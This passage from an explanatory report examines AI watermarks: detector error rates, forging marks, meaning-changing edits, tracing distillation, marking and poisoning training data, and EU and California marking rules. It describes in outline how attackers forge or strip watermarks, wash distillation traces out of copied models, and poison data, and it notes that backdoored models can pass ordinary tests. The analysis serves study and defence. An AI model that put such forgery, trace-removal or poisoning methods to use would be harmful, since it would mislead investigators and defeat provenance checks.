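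A positive result is much more likely to be correct when there was already good reason for suspicion. If a detector catches 80% of marked passages and wrongly flags 1% of unmarked ones, a positive raises the odds that a passage is marked 80-fold. If other evidence already gives a teacher even odds that an essay is marked, a positive raises the probability to about 99%. In a routine scan of every essay, positives may be wrong more often than right. Using several companies' detectors also adds false alarms. Three detectors that each wrongly flag 1% of unmarked passages will together flag about 3%, if their errors are independent.

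The detection rate can also be much lower than OpenAI's figure. Nemecek and colleagues tested the open-source version of SynthID-Text and detected its watermark in only 39% of 200-token passages and 56% to 59% of 400-token passages, at a 1% false positive rate. Sander and colleagues had reported 89% for 200-token answers at a stricter setting, so the result evidently depends heavily on the model, the texts and the detector. If 1% of passages were marked, a detector with a 39% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate would be right about only about 28% of the passages it flagged.

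Nobody outside Anthropic can do this calculation for Claude with real figures. The Next Web (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had published neither a false positive rate nor a rate of missed marks.

### When the advertised rate is wrong

The calculation also assumes that a detector set to a 1% false positive rate actually has that rate. Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this on unmarked content in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* and found that the real rate was often much higher.

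A provider's false alarm rate can be higher than the guaranteed one because many guarantees hold only on average over all possible keys, whereas a provider normally uses one key for everything. Dao and colleagues give the example of a method in which 90% of keys never flag human writing and the other 10% flag a tenth of it. The average false alarm rate is 1%, but a provider that picks one of the bad keys has a rate of 10%. Across 1,000 keys, the team's own version of textGrain averaged close to 1%, but some keys were well above that.

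No formula gives the scores that SynthID-Text's main detector should assign to unmarked text, so whoever runs the detector sets the threshold using a sample of unmarked text. The threshold is reliable only for text similar to that sample. When Dao and colleagues ran the detector on unmarked Python code, it wrongly flagged about 34% on average, and the false-alarm rate exceeded the intended 1% with every key. At that average rate, if 10% of a company's code files were marked, at most a quarter of the flagged files would be marked, even if the detector caught every marked file. Google and Anthropic don't publish their exact settings, so their own detectors may do better. But a positive on code deserves little weight until they publish results for code.

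Dao and colleagues propose a stricter threshold for methods with a guarantee that holds on average. If the average false positive rate over all keys is at most t, the share of keys with a rate above a can't be more than t/a. To keep the share of such keys below b, the provider sets

t = a × b

With a and b both at 0.5%, t is 0.0025%, or one false alarm in 40,000 instead of one in 100. The team reports that this reduces detection only slightly for most watermarks. But the loss could be severe for short passages. Under the same assumptions as in the table, OpenAI's detection rate would fall from 80% to about 19% at 200 tokens, and from 95% to about 47% at 400 tokens.

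This correction doesn't work for detectors like SynthID-Text's, because their error depends on how the checked text differs from the sample. Dao and colleagues recommend against using such detectors where a false accusation would do serious harm. A provider could also test the key it uses on many kinds of unmarked text and publish the results, which would help users more than a single advertised rate.

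### Would a detection hold up in court?

In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (July 2026), Tamim and Khan assessed three text watermarks against the Daubert criteria, which US federal judges use to decide whether to admit scientific evidence. They concluded that all three fail the criteria that a method have a known error rate and agreed standards for its use.

SynthID-Text performed particularly poorly in these tests. Its detector wrongly flagged 10 of 184 unmarked texts (5.4%), including a standard typing-test sentence. A small language model then paraphrased the marked texts that the detector had caught, and the detector missed 58 of the 59 paraphrases.

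But the detector had caught only 6 of the 30 marked texts before anyone paraphrased them. The 59 paraphrases were different versions of those six texts, which is very little evidence for a rate of 98%. The texts were only 50 tokens long, a quarter of the length that the drafters of the EU's transparency code chose as a threshold. Tamim and Khan used an open-source version of SynthID-Text with a fixed threshold, and say that they can't draw conclusions about Google's system. The study is a good reason not to rely on detections in very short texts, but it may indicate little about how deployed detectors perform on a full page.

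Easy removal makes a negative watermark result weak evidence, but it doesn't make a positive result on the original text any less reliable. Tamim and Khan overlook this when they imagine a defence lawyer who destroys the prosecution's evidence by paraphrasing a marked text in court and showing that the detector no longer finds the watermark. The original text still has its watermark. The false positive rate matters far more to the defendant, and a court would need that rate for the type and length of text in the case.

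### Forging a mark

Some false detections are accidental, but someone can also cause one on purpose by forging a mark, for instance to blame an AI company for harmful text. In a study published in May, the European Commission (2026) includes how hard a mark is to learn and forge among its criteria for judging text-marking methods.

An attacker can forge a text watermark without its key. ETH SRI Lab's *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark* describes the lab's earlier attack on other leading methods. The researchers collected many watermarked answers from a model, learned the watermark's pattern from them, and could then produce as much fluent forged text as they wanted.

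The same attack was much less successful against SynthID-Text, which the group calls hard to forge. A forgery counted as successful only if the text was high quality and fooled the detector at a false positive rate of 0.1%. But the group hadn't adapted its attack to SynthID-Text, and Tamim and Khan cite later work by Yi and colleagues (2025) that extends forgery attacks to it. The result suggests that SynthID-Text resisted one general attack, which doesn't establish that it can't be forged.

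Pang (2024) describes a trade-off between resistance to removal and resistance to forgery. For example, a watermark that bases each word choice on fewer preceding tokens is harder to remove but easier to forge.

An attacker with one leaked watermarked picture can make unmarked pictures look marked, without access to the image generator or knowledge of how its watermark works. Zhu and colleagues tested this existing attack against several watermarks hidden in a diffusion model's starting noise. The forgeries reached an AUC of nearly 1.0, meaning that the detector almost always gave a randomly chosen forgery a higher score than a randomly chosen unmarked picture. The tests covered only this type of watermark, so the result may not apply to trained encoders such as Google's SynthID.

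Zhu and colleagues' defence varies the watermark's position and timing according to what the picture shows, so a pattern copied from a picture of a dog shouldn't match a picture of a street. It resisted forgery better than existing methods, but the team assumed the attacker didn't know about the defence. An attacker who did might copy the pattern from a leaked picture that resembled the target.

Someone may be able to discredit a genuine photograph without forging a watermark. If they make a trivial edit with an AI image tool, the tool may add a real watermark, and a careless reader of the detector's result would conclude that the whole scene was synthetic.

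### Edits that keep the mark and change the meaning

A watermark that survives small edits can survive one that changes the meaning of the text. Suppose a model writes a 300-token answer that advises taking no more than four tablets a day, and somebody changes "four" to "fourteen". If each token choice depends on the four tokens before it, the edit disturbs about five positions and leaves more than 98% of the signal. The detector will still attribute the text to the model, so the model appears to have given dangerous advice.

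Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks*, measured how well existing watermarks reveal such changes. They swapped some words at random, or had a language model reverse the sentiment of a text by changing a limited number of words. At a 1% false alarm rate, no single watermark revealed more than 23.1% of the altered texts, and SynthID-Text revealed at most 13%. A watermark based on meaning, designed to survive rewording, revealed none in six of the eight tests.

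A digital signature should reveal any change to a text, but it is hard to build into the wording. Feng and colleagues tested an earlier method, Bileve, which signs the sequence of tokens. When software converts the finished text back into tokens, it may divide some words differently, and the signature then fails. This happened with 91.1% of unedited texts. Bileve also made the writing much less natural, with six times the perplexity of Feng and colleagues' own method. Signed metadata avoids these problems for files, but copying the text out of a file removes the signature.

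Feng and colleagues instead put two watermarks in the same text, a robust one and a fragile one. The robust watermark depends on only a few nearby words, so most of it survives an edit. The fragile one depends on all the preceding text, so an edit disrupts it from that point on. The detector reports the text as intact if it finds both watermarks and as tampered with if it finds only the robust one. This method detected 89.5% to 100% of the altered texts, again at a 1% false alarm rate.

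The robust and fragile watermarks both depend on influencing the model's word choices, which can only be influenced so much, so strengthening one weakens the other. In one set of tests, the detector attributed 92.4% of paraphrased texts to the model when the robust watermark had four times the weight of the fragile one, but only 82.0% when they had equal weight. Changes to the last few words may also go undetected, because little text follows them.

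A report of tampering doesn't imply bad intentions. Correcting a spelling mistake early in a text could trigger the same report as changing a dose. An accurate quotation from the middle of an answer would probably look altered too, because the detector wouldn't have the earlier text that the fragile watermark depends on. The method is therefore better suited to complete documents, such as official statements, than to the excerpts people share online.

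### Who should be able to use the detector?

OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict their text detectors but let anyone check certain files. Rijo reports that OpenAI grants researchers and expert organisations access case by case, and that it says it keeps the tool off the public web because of the risk of missed watermarks and false positives. Anthropic offers its detector in a private preview to groups such as regulators, police, news organisations, fact-checkers, researchers and educational organisations. Some companies that need to check their own Claude output to comply with EU law also have access, and Anthropic says it plans to widen access.

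One argument for restricting access to watermark detectors is that honest people could misuse them. With a public detector, any employer or teacher could scan everyone's writing and treat a positive result as proof. Nemecek and colleagues note that OpenAI was already worried in 2024 that even a low false positive rate would produce many false accusations at scale. OpenAI also expected detection to have a greater effect on people writing in a second language, who rely more on AI for help.

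The other argument for restricting the detector is that attackers could use it to test their work. This argument is stronger for forgery than for removal, because without the detector a forger can't easily tell whether a forgery works. But restricting the detector doesn't stop a forger from collecting marked text, which anyone with access to the model can do.

Ball (2026) argues in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* that the marks have little value to ordinary readers who can't check them. A public detector would only partly solve this because, as Ball also points out, people can't use a tool they don't know exists. Ball wants companies to explain beside the "generate" button which outputs have marks and who can check them. Such a notice would cost very little and wouldn't help an attacker much.

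Nemecek and colleagues see a bigger problem in restricted access, which prevents outsiders from verifying the companies' claims. They call for accredited audits and shared test procedures, and want auditors to have a detector that gives a confidence score instead of only a yes or no. An early draft of the EU's code of practice, quoted by PYMNTS, went further and called for users and other interested parties to have free tools that give confidence scores. A score would help a reader judge a borderline result, but it would also show an attacker whether each change was bringing the text closer to the threshold.

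A reasonable compromise is to give auditors full scores and the public a limited number of yes-or-no checks. The public tool should reject passages that are too short or of a kind for which the provider hasn't measured the false positive rate. It should also state that a positive result may mean the model only translated or edited someone's writing.

Restricted access is hardest to defend when an institution uses a detector to accuse someone. A university may qualify for Anthropic's preview when its students don't, so a student could face a result they can't check. Rerunning the detector on the same text wouldn't help, because it would give the same answer. The university should at least give the student the exact text it tested, the threshold and the measured false positive rate for that kind of writing. It should also look for other evidence, such as drafts, before deciding.

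## Using marks to trace and control training data

Restricted access to detectors also limits how people can use marks on the input side. An output mark becomes an input-side control when someone uses it to decide what goes into a dataset, or to find out what a model learned from. Owners can also mark or poison their own work before anyone trains a model on it.

| Use | Who holds the key | Evidence needed | What counts as failure |
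|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering out machine-made text | Each AI provider | The filtered data make a better model | Most machine text gets through, or much human text goes |
| Tracing distillation | The provider that suspects copying | The suspect model follows the key more than chance allows | The test flags an honest model or misses known copies |
| Marking a dataset | The data's owner | The model reproduces something it could hardly have learned elsewhere | Cleaning or later training removes the mark |
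| Protective poisoning with a warning watermark | The owner and authorised users | Unauthorised training goes badly and authorised training goes well | A copier cleans the data, or an honest user gets no warning |

### Keeping machine-made text out

By 2024, Shumailov and colleagues and others had described model collapse, in which a model gets much worse when it trains mostly on its own output, as *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) recounts. A bell curve gives the simplest example. Draw n values from it, fit a new curve to them, draw n values from the new curve, and repeat. Each fit slightly underestimates the spread, so after t rounds the expected variance is

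(1 − 1/n)^t

of the original. With 100 values per round, 37% of the variance is left after 100 rounds and less than 1% after 500. In a language model, the equivalent would be the loss of rare facts and unusual phrasing.

Later research made the problem look more manageable. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), collapse is inevitable if the training data are purely synthetic, but adding synthetic data to the real data in each generation, instead of replacing the real data, can reduce it. In the bell-curve example, drawing a tenth of the values from the original curve in every round would keep the variance at about 95% of its original value.

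Real models may collapse more easily. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) reports that small, fixed shares of real data don't stop collapse but that enough human data can, though it leaves open how much is needed. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a result by Dohmatob and colleagues in which collapse persists even with mixed data.

Part of the disagreement may be about definitions. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines collapse as performing significantly worse than a model trained on the same amount of natural data. A model that levels off at a somewhat lower quality could meet that definition without becoming useless. A developer that keeps its older human text probably faces this milder loss.

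A developer filtering a web crawl could use watermarks to identify machine-made pages. But each provider's key detects only that provider's text, so the developer would need enough access to every major provider's restricted detector to check billions of pages.

Suppose 40% of newly crawled pages are machine-made, half of those carry marks the developer can test for, and the detectors find 80% of the marks. Filtering then lowers the machine-made share only to 29%. If the developer can test only for its own mark, which is on a tenth of the machine-made pages, the share falls to 38%. Text from unmarked models and heavily edited text would remain in either case.

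False alarms could also distort the data. In one test, SynthID-Text's main detector wrongly flagged about a third of unmarked Python code, so a developer using it as a filter could lose that share of its human-written code.

For now, the most practical use of watermarks is to keep a provider's own output out of its next model's training data, since the provider already has the detection key. Other developers can use methods that need no key. *ForTIFAI* (2025) describes a training method that ignores tokens the model already predicts very confidently, because these are more likely to be machine-made. Models using this method could be trained on more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapse began.

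Developers also train on synthetic text deliberately, so they shouldn't automatically reject marked text. The mark would be more useful as a record of origin that lets them control the mixture of training data.

### How a model inherits a watermark

A text watermark makes certain words more likely after certain short contexts. A student model trained on the text can learn these preferences, and researchers call such text "radioactive". These traces are useful because it is very hard to tell whether a model trained on an unmarked text. For language-model pretraining, most detection methods do little better than chance, according to studies cited by Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026) in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*.

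Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, turned the effect into a statistical test. They had one Llama model write 100,000 instructions and answers with a green-list watermark, then fine-tuned an older Llama model on datasets containing different shares of this text. If a model has never trained on text marked with the key, each of its predictions is green with probability γ, as in unmarked text. For G green predictions among N distinct ones, the test calculates

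p = probability of at least G green predictions out of N by chance

A small p is evidence that the model trained on marked text. With this many predictions, even a slight bias towards green tokens gives a small p. For N = 225,000 and γ = 0.25, a model with no bias would be expected to make 56,250 green predictions, with a standard deviation of about 205. A model that picked green tokens 25.4% of the time would make 900 more, which gives a p below one in 100,000.

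Like ordinary detection, the test ignores repeats. It also ignores contexts that already appear in the prompt, because the model might be copying a marked phrase from there. Without this second rule, the test gave false positives, with p-values below 10⁻³⁰, for models that had never trained on marked text.

How much marked text the test needs depends on what the tester has access to:

| Access to the suspect model | Provider kept the text it generated for the suspect | Provider has no such record |
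|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1% of the data is enough | About 5% |
| Answers only | 1% is enough | About 10% |

These figures are for a p-value below one in 100,000. A tester who has the model's weights feeds marked text through the model and records its prediction at every position. A tester who can see only the model's answers needs roughly 10,000 queries and scores only the words that follow contexts common in the provider's marked text. The tester should also question the model on the subjects and in the language of the suspected copying. When a student model had trained on marked English text, the evidence was much weaker in other languages.

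### Tracing distillation with TextSeal

*TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) applied the test to a more realistic kind of copying. The TextSeal watermark, the forerunner of Meta's TextSeal2, builds on Aaronson's method but switches at random between two keys so that answers vary. A 14-billion-parameter teacher wrote step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, and the researchers fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter student on the 2,352 solutions that passed quality checks. The student's score on a school mathematics test rose from 64.5% to 79.9%. The watermark test found the watermark with p = 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹⁰. Aaronson's method and SynthID-Text also left clear traces.

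This result is impressive but came from very favourable conditions. The team had the student model's weights and tested it on the same solutions it had trained on. A company that suspects a rival usually has only the rival model's answers, and may not know which accounts collected the data.

The trace is much harder to find without those advantages. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) looked for it in student models' answers to unrelated prompts. When the watermark based each word on the three preceding tokens, as TextSeal does, a million tokens of output weren't enough to detect the trace. Longer contexts repeat less often, so the student has fewer chances to learn each preference.

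Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, developed a better test for this situation. Their detector calculates the direction in which training on the suspect's answers would push the parameters of a small, fixed model. It does the same for the teacher's answers under the real key and under M decoy keys that the teacher never used. After removing the directions that unmarked models also produce, it ranks the keys by how closely they match the suspect:

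p = (1 + number of decoys that match at least as well as the real key) / (M + 1)

If the real key ranks first against 999 decoys, p = 0.001. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this test detected 79% of copied models when the watermark used the shortest of the three context lengths tested, and 45% when it used the longest. The older test detected 29% and 1.3%, respectively. The copied models were students trained on mathematical reasoning, so a provider would need to repeat the tests for other skills.

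Another way to strengthen the trace is to choose marked words that a student will learn easily. Xu and colleagues use a small stand-in model to guess what the student would learn. Their watermark adjusts the teacher's score for each token in proportion to

q × (g − L)

where q is the stand-in's probability for that token, g is 1 if the token is green and 0 if it isn't, and L is the total probability of all green tokens. If L is 0.4, a green token with a 30% probability gets a boost of 0.18, while one with a 1% probability gets only 0.006. At the same teacher accuracy on mathematics problems, this improved p from 0.09 to 0.01. That is still weak evidence for an accusation, and the method isn't distortion-free.

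A trace can pass even to a student model that never trains on the teacher's text. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), the students learned from an evaluator's numerical scores and still picked up a detectable pattern in how they solved problems and presented answers.

A positive test doesn't prove deliberate copying. Sander and colleagues noted in 2024 that paid annotators sometimes use ChatGPT for their tasks, so a company could train on marked text without knowing it. The provider should set the key, the subject and the threshold before testing.

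### Can the copier wash the trace out?

Ordinary further training weakens the trace but often doesn't remove it. When Sander and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a student a second time on human-written text, the p-value rose from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, which is still strong evidence. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, the trace survived compression and reinforcement learning. Continued training on clean data made it harder to detect from answers alone, but it remained easy to find in the weights.

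A copier who tries to remove the trace can do much better. Pan and colleagues eliminated it in every setting they tested, and their best approach kept the student about as capable as one trained without removal. That approach left the student's weights unchanged, so an investigator who obtained the weights might still find the trace. The tests also predate Chang and colleagues' detector and don't show whether it would have missed the trace.

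A copier without the key can't directly check whether the mark has gone, according to *MarkTune* (2025), which describes a watermark built into a model's weights. In its test, copying the model into a student model of the same size reduced detection only from 98.2% to 91.6%. But a copier who uses a strong removal method may not need to check. Tracing is therefore more likely to catch careless copying than a determined effort to hide it, and a negative result is poor evidence that no copying took place.

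### Marking a dataset

Writers and publishers can also mark human-written data. The word-pair method described earlier alters a dataset's statistics. Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025) instead add passages about an invented person or thing, as described in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*. Models memorised the inventions better when there were more passages and when the passages were longer and gave more varied details.

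The owner's secret here is the list of invented facts. Suppose an owner picks each fact at random from four equally plausible options and later asks a model 20 multiple-choice questions about them. A model that never saw the passages would get about five right. It would get 14 or more right only about three times in 100,000, so such a score would be strong evidence that the passages had reached the model's training data. The score wouldn't show who copied the passages, because the model might have learned the facts from another site that had reposted the text.

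Cui and colleagues designed the passages to read naturally because developers' filters may remove odd strings. A developer that screens out false claims would still want to catch these passages, which puts its interests somewhat at odds with the owner's. Later training can also make a model forget the facts. An owner should at least avoid inventing facts that could hurt someone who believed them, such as a drug dose.

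### Poisoning pictures to protect them

Some owners want to prevent training rather than detect it. Glaze and Nightshade, two tools for artists, alter pictures to protect them from image generators. Experiments with related methods show that this can work. In *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Zhu, Yu and Gao (2025) tested "unlearnable" pictures, which contain faint changes that stop a model from learning anything useful. A classifier trained on them recognised ordinary pictures only 10.8% of the time, about the same as guessing among ten categories. The simulated attack on LAION-400M also suggests that poisoning can work on a large dataset.

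This protection may not carry over to artists. Zhu and colleagues didn't test Glaze or Nightshade, and they used tiny pictures and small classifiers rather than image generators. A generator may train on a lot of clean art alongside one artist's poisoned pictures. Developers can also clean pictures before training, and the AI editing that removes faint watermarks might also remove faint poison. A convincing test would be to train the same generator on protected and unprotected versions of an artist's work, after normal resizing and cleaning, and compare how well it imitated the artist.

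Protective poison can also harm people who have permission to use the data. Zhu and colleagues therefore propose adding a watermark to the poisoned data. In their example, a company publishes poisoned dashcam pictures and gives approved laboratories a secret key. The laboratories use the key to confirm that the pictures are poisoned, then run the company's software to remove the poison. Anyone else gets pictures that are nearly useless for training.

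The detector multiplies each of a picture's d pixel values by the matching number in the key and adds up the results. If the watermark changes q of those values by an amount ε, it adds about qε to the score. Scores of unmarked pictures vary by roughly √d, so the watermark stands out when q is larger than about √d/ε. If the poisoner reserves separate pixels for the watermark, only those q values count towards the score. The variation then falls to roughly √q, so q only needs to be larger than about 1/ε².

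Reserving more pixels for the watermark makes it easier to detect but leaves less room for the poison. In one set of tests, on pictures with about 3,000 values each, reserving 500 of them gave nearly perfect detection, and the classifier still did no better than guessing. Reserving 2,500 made detection perfect, but the classifier's accuracy recovered to 89%, so the protection failed. When a third party instead added the watermark on top of finished poison, this poison still worked even with 3,000 values marked.

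The scheme depends on every approved user keeping the key secret. Zhu and colleagues suggest changing keys every month, but this wouldn't protect copies already downloaded if an old key and the removal software leaked. Also, only people who register see the warning, so a developer whose crawler collects the pictures without the key would unknowingly train on poisoned pictures, whether or not it meant to ignore the owner's wishes.

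A public notice would deal with that case better. De argues in *The missing layer in AI transparency* that labelling content as AI-generated doesn't specify what an AI system may do with it, and calls for machine-readable permissions. An owner could use a machine-readable notice to mark protected pictures as poisoned and not for training. Developers who respected the notice could then skip the pictures, and the poison would affect only those who ignored it.

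## What the law requires for training data and for outputs

A notice that pictures are poisoned affects only developers who choose to respect it. However, several governments legally require AI outputs to be marked or training data to be disclosed. Most of these rules took effect in 2025 and 2026, so there has been little enforcement so far.

Some rules about training data are disclosure rules, which require a developer to describe its data publicly or to a regulator. Others are safety rules, which require the data to meet some standard. A developer that never screened its data for poison can comply with a disclosure rule by saying so.

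The duties also differ in how much an authority can check without the company's help:

| Duty | What an authority can check from outside | What only the company can show |
|---|---|---|
| Mark outputs | Whether new content has a mark, and whether the mark survives editing | What information the mark holds; how the company set the detector's threshold |
| Disclose training data | Whether the description exists and covers the required points | Whether the description is complete |
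| Keep training data safe | Almost nothing, because a backdoored model can pass ordinary tests | Sources, logs, screening results and the model's weights |

### The European Union: marking outputs

The EU's AI Act covers both training data and outputs, and its duties take effect in stages. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), an amending regulation adopted in July, postponed several of these duties and added a new ban.

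| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Public summary of training content, for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Machine-readable marks on outputs, for new systems |
| 2 December 2026 | Marks, for systems already on the market; ban on systems that make sexual deepfakes without consent or child abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Public summary, for older general-purpose models |
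| 2 December 2027 | Data quality and resistance to poisoning, for high-risk uses such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | The same, for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices |

Under Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act, providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output so that software can detect it as AI-generated. The law sets four tests for the marks, which have to be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable, but only as far as the technology allows. Cost, the type of content and the state of the art all affect how much a provider has to do.

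*Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out how a provider can comply. The code requires two layers, signed metadata and a watermark, for pictures, sound, video and text inside files such as PDFs. Free-form text, such as an answer in a chat window, can't hold metadata, so a watermark is enough. A single layer is also enough for some closed products whose output can't leave the device. A provider may use another technique if it can prove that the technique works at least as well.

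The code exempts "very short text" and requires a watermark on free-form text longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 words. Many product reviews and social media posts therefore need no watermark, although they are among the easiest kinds of machine text to pass off as human.

The Commission's guidelines on Article 50 add further exceptions. According to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act — Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026), a law firm's summary, the guidelines treat translation, like spellchecking, as standard editing that needs no mark, while summaries and substantial rewrites do need one. Claude's watermark would normally mark every translation, which is more than the guidelines require. Providers may also leave out marks in closed business settings with suitable safeguards, but open-source systems get no general exemption.

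### How the code defines the four tests

| Test | What a signatory has to achieve |
|---|---|
| Effective | People can use the detector and understand its result |
| Reliable | Low error rates on marked and other content, measured across lengths and subjects |
| Robust | Marks survive ordinary edits and resist deliberate removal and copying |
| Interoperable | People can detect marks from different companies' systems |

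Bontcheva and colleagues set no minimum detection rate or maximum false positive rate. Until recognised benchmarks exist, a provider tests its own marks and reports the results. One provider could claim compliance with a detector that finds 80% of 200-token passages, and another with a detector that finds 39%. A regulator would have to decide whether the weaker detector matches the state of the art. That may be easier once several companies have published results on the same texts.

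A provider's marks have to pass the four tests in combination. For a picture, signed metadata can provide most of the interoperability and the watermark most of the robustness. A text watermark has to pass all four tests on its own. The code counts paraphrasing and repeated translation as ordinary processing that marks should survive, but either one removes most of textGrain's signal.

OpenAI could still argue that textGrain complies, because the duty applies only as far as is technically feasible. Faegre Drinker notes that the guidelines don't fully resolve this difficulty, and that cost alone doesn't excuse leaving text unmarked. How much the law requires of text watermarks will therefore depend largely on regulators' first decisions.

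Providers must also offer a detector, normally free of charge. They may restrict a text detector to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists, researchers and educational organisations, but only until more reliable methods become standard. Anyone who checks a file can ask for a signed record of the result that includes the time and a hash of the content. In a dispute, both sides could use this record to confirm which text the detector examined. But students aren't on the code's list of experts, so an accused student might still have no access to the detector.

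By 2 February 2027, signatories also have to make their watermark detectors work together. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), they can accept queries through a standard interface, run a shared detector, put a publicly readable "signpost" in the content that shows which detector to use, or choose another method that works comparably well.

A signpost would reduce false alarms, because a newsroom would need to run only one detector instead of every company's. But someone could remove the signpost or copy it onto other content. An earlier draft of the code required a publicly readable watermark for pictures, sound and video, but the final version offers it only as one option.

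### Who has signed, and who enforces the rules

About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July 2026, according to the European Commission (2026). By 18 November, 266 had signed, with 103 signing the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers. Deployers have a separate duty to visibly label deepfakes and some published text about matters of public interest. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the provider section. The list doesn't include xAI, Midjourney or DeepSeek.

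Signing the code of practice is voluntary and doesn't prove compliance. A company that hasn't signed may have to compare its own measures with the code and may receive more requests for information, according to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026). A company that signs must sign a whole section, not individual commitments.

Fines for unmarked output can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026). A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts.

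The Commission's AI Office supervises most AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider, which would normally include ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other systems. Under the European Parliament and Council's amendments, the AI Office can order a company to give it access to a system, keep relevant data and explain how the system works. It can also inspect premises in the EU.

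These powers matter less for checking marks than for checking training data, because an inspector can generate a thousand pictures through an ordinary account, compress them, and run them through the provider's detector. The code guarantees authorities free access to that detector, including for text. An inspector can also run human-made content through it to measure the false positive rate, but would need the company's help to find out whether a watermark secretly identifies users.

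No fines for missing marks had been reported by early December 2026. The grace period for older systems had only just ended, on 2 December (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Content generated before 2 August doesn't need a mark, so an unmarked picture found online isn't proof of a violation unless the authority can show when it was generated.

### The European Union: disclosing training data

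Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. Providers use the Commission's template, issued in July 2025, to list their main datasets and state whether they used scraped, licensed, user or synthetic data. They also list the top 10% of scraped domains by amount of content taken. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

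The list could show that a provider had taken a lot of text from a known propaganda site. It would be much less useful against an attacker who posts short comments on thousands of ordinary sites, since the listed domains might all look respectable. A network of many small sites could also fall below the cut-off. Outsiders can compare the summary with other evidence, such as website owners' records of visits by the provider's crawler, but they can't easily prove that the summary omits a dataset.

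Providers also have to keep more detailed documentation for the AI Office, covering where the data came from, how they cleaned and filtered it, and how they looked for unsuitable sources. This documentation is more useful than the public summary for investigating poisoning because it can show which checks a company carried out. Providers of most open-source models are exempt from this duty but must still publish the summary.

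### The European Union: keeping data safe

The AI Act's main safety rules for training data apply only to high-risk systems. Under Article 10, their training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Providers must document where the data came from and examine them for biases. Article 15 requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning attacks on the training data or on pre-trained components.

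The EU AI Act normally treats a bank's tool for deciding who gets a loan as high-risk, even if its model is small, but it doesn't treat a general-purpose chatbot as high-risk merely because it is powerful. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties to reduce systemic risks. A 2025 code of practice lists filtering the training data among the possible measures, but providers can choose others, so the law doesn't oblige every leading developer to filter out dangerous knowledge.

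A bank that fine-tunes another company's model for lending depends on that company for information about the pretraining data. The amended Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. Free and open-source tools are exempt, but general-purpose models aren't, even under an open licence. The requirement may be hard to apply when a bank downloads a model and has no other dealings with its developer.

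The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The delay gives companies time to prepare, but it leaves more systems permanently outside the rules. A recruitment tool already on the market by 2 December 2027 has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, and its provider can keep selling new copies of the same version. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

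To check compliance with Article 15, an authority would need the source records, the screening results and preferably the weights. It could then check whether the provider verified its hashes and how many known poisoned examples the screening caught in a test. That would show whether the provider took reasonable precautions.

### A ban that depends on what the model can make

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has also banned certain systems that generate sexual deepfakes of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the ban if the system is intended for this purpose, or if it lacks adequate safeguards and such output is foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical changes. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to Jarovsky.

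Input-side controls can help make such a system lawful, but a watermark can't. The introductory text of the European Parliament and Council's regulation lists "data cleaning" among the possible safeguards, along with training the model to refuse and filtering its output. This gives providers of image generators a legal reason to remove explicit adult pictures from their training data.

Regulators can check compliance from outside more easily for this ban than for the rules on poisoning, because they can try to make the system produce prohibited material. The regulation allows authorised testing of this kind where national law permits it. A test that produces no prohibited material is weaker evidence for an open-weight model, because users can alter the model.

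### California: marks for media and a description of the data

California regulates training data and outputs in two separate laws. One of them, the AI Transparency Act (SB 942), covers providers of generative systems with more than a million monthly users. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, delayed its start from 1 January to 2 August 2026, the same day as the EU's marking duty.

SB 942 requires a hidden disclosure in AI-generated pictures, video and audio, but not in text. The disclosure must, as far as technically feasible, identify the provider, the system and version, and the time of creation, and include a unique identifier. The EU's code only encourages most of these details. SB 942 also requires providers to offer users a visible label and give the public a free detector. The Attorney General can therefore test most marks without asking the company for anything.

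The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A single violation that lasted a year would cost about $1.8 million, far below the EU's maximum and small for a leading AI company. The total could be higher if a court counted several violations on the same day.

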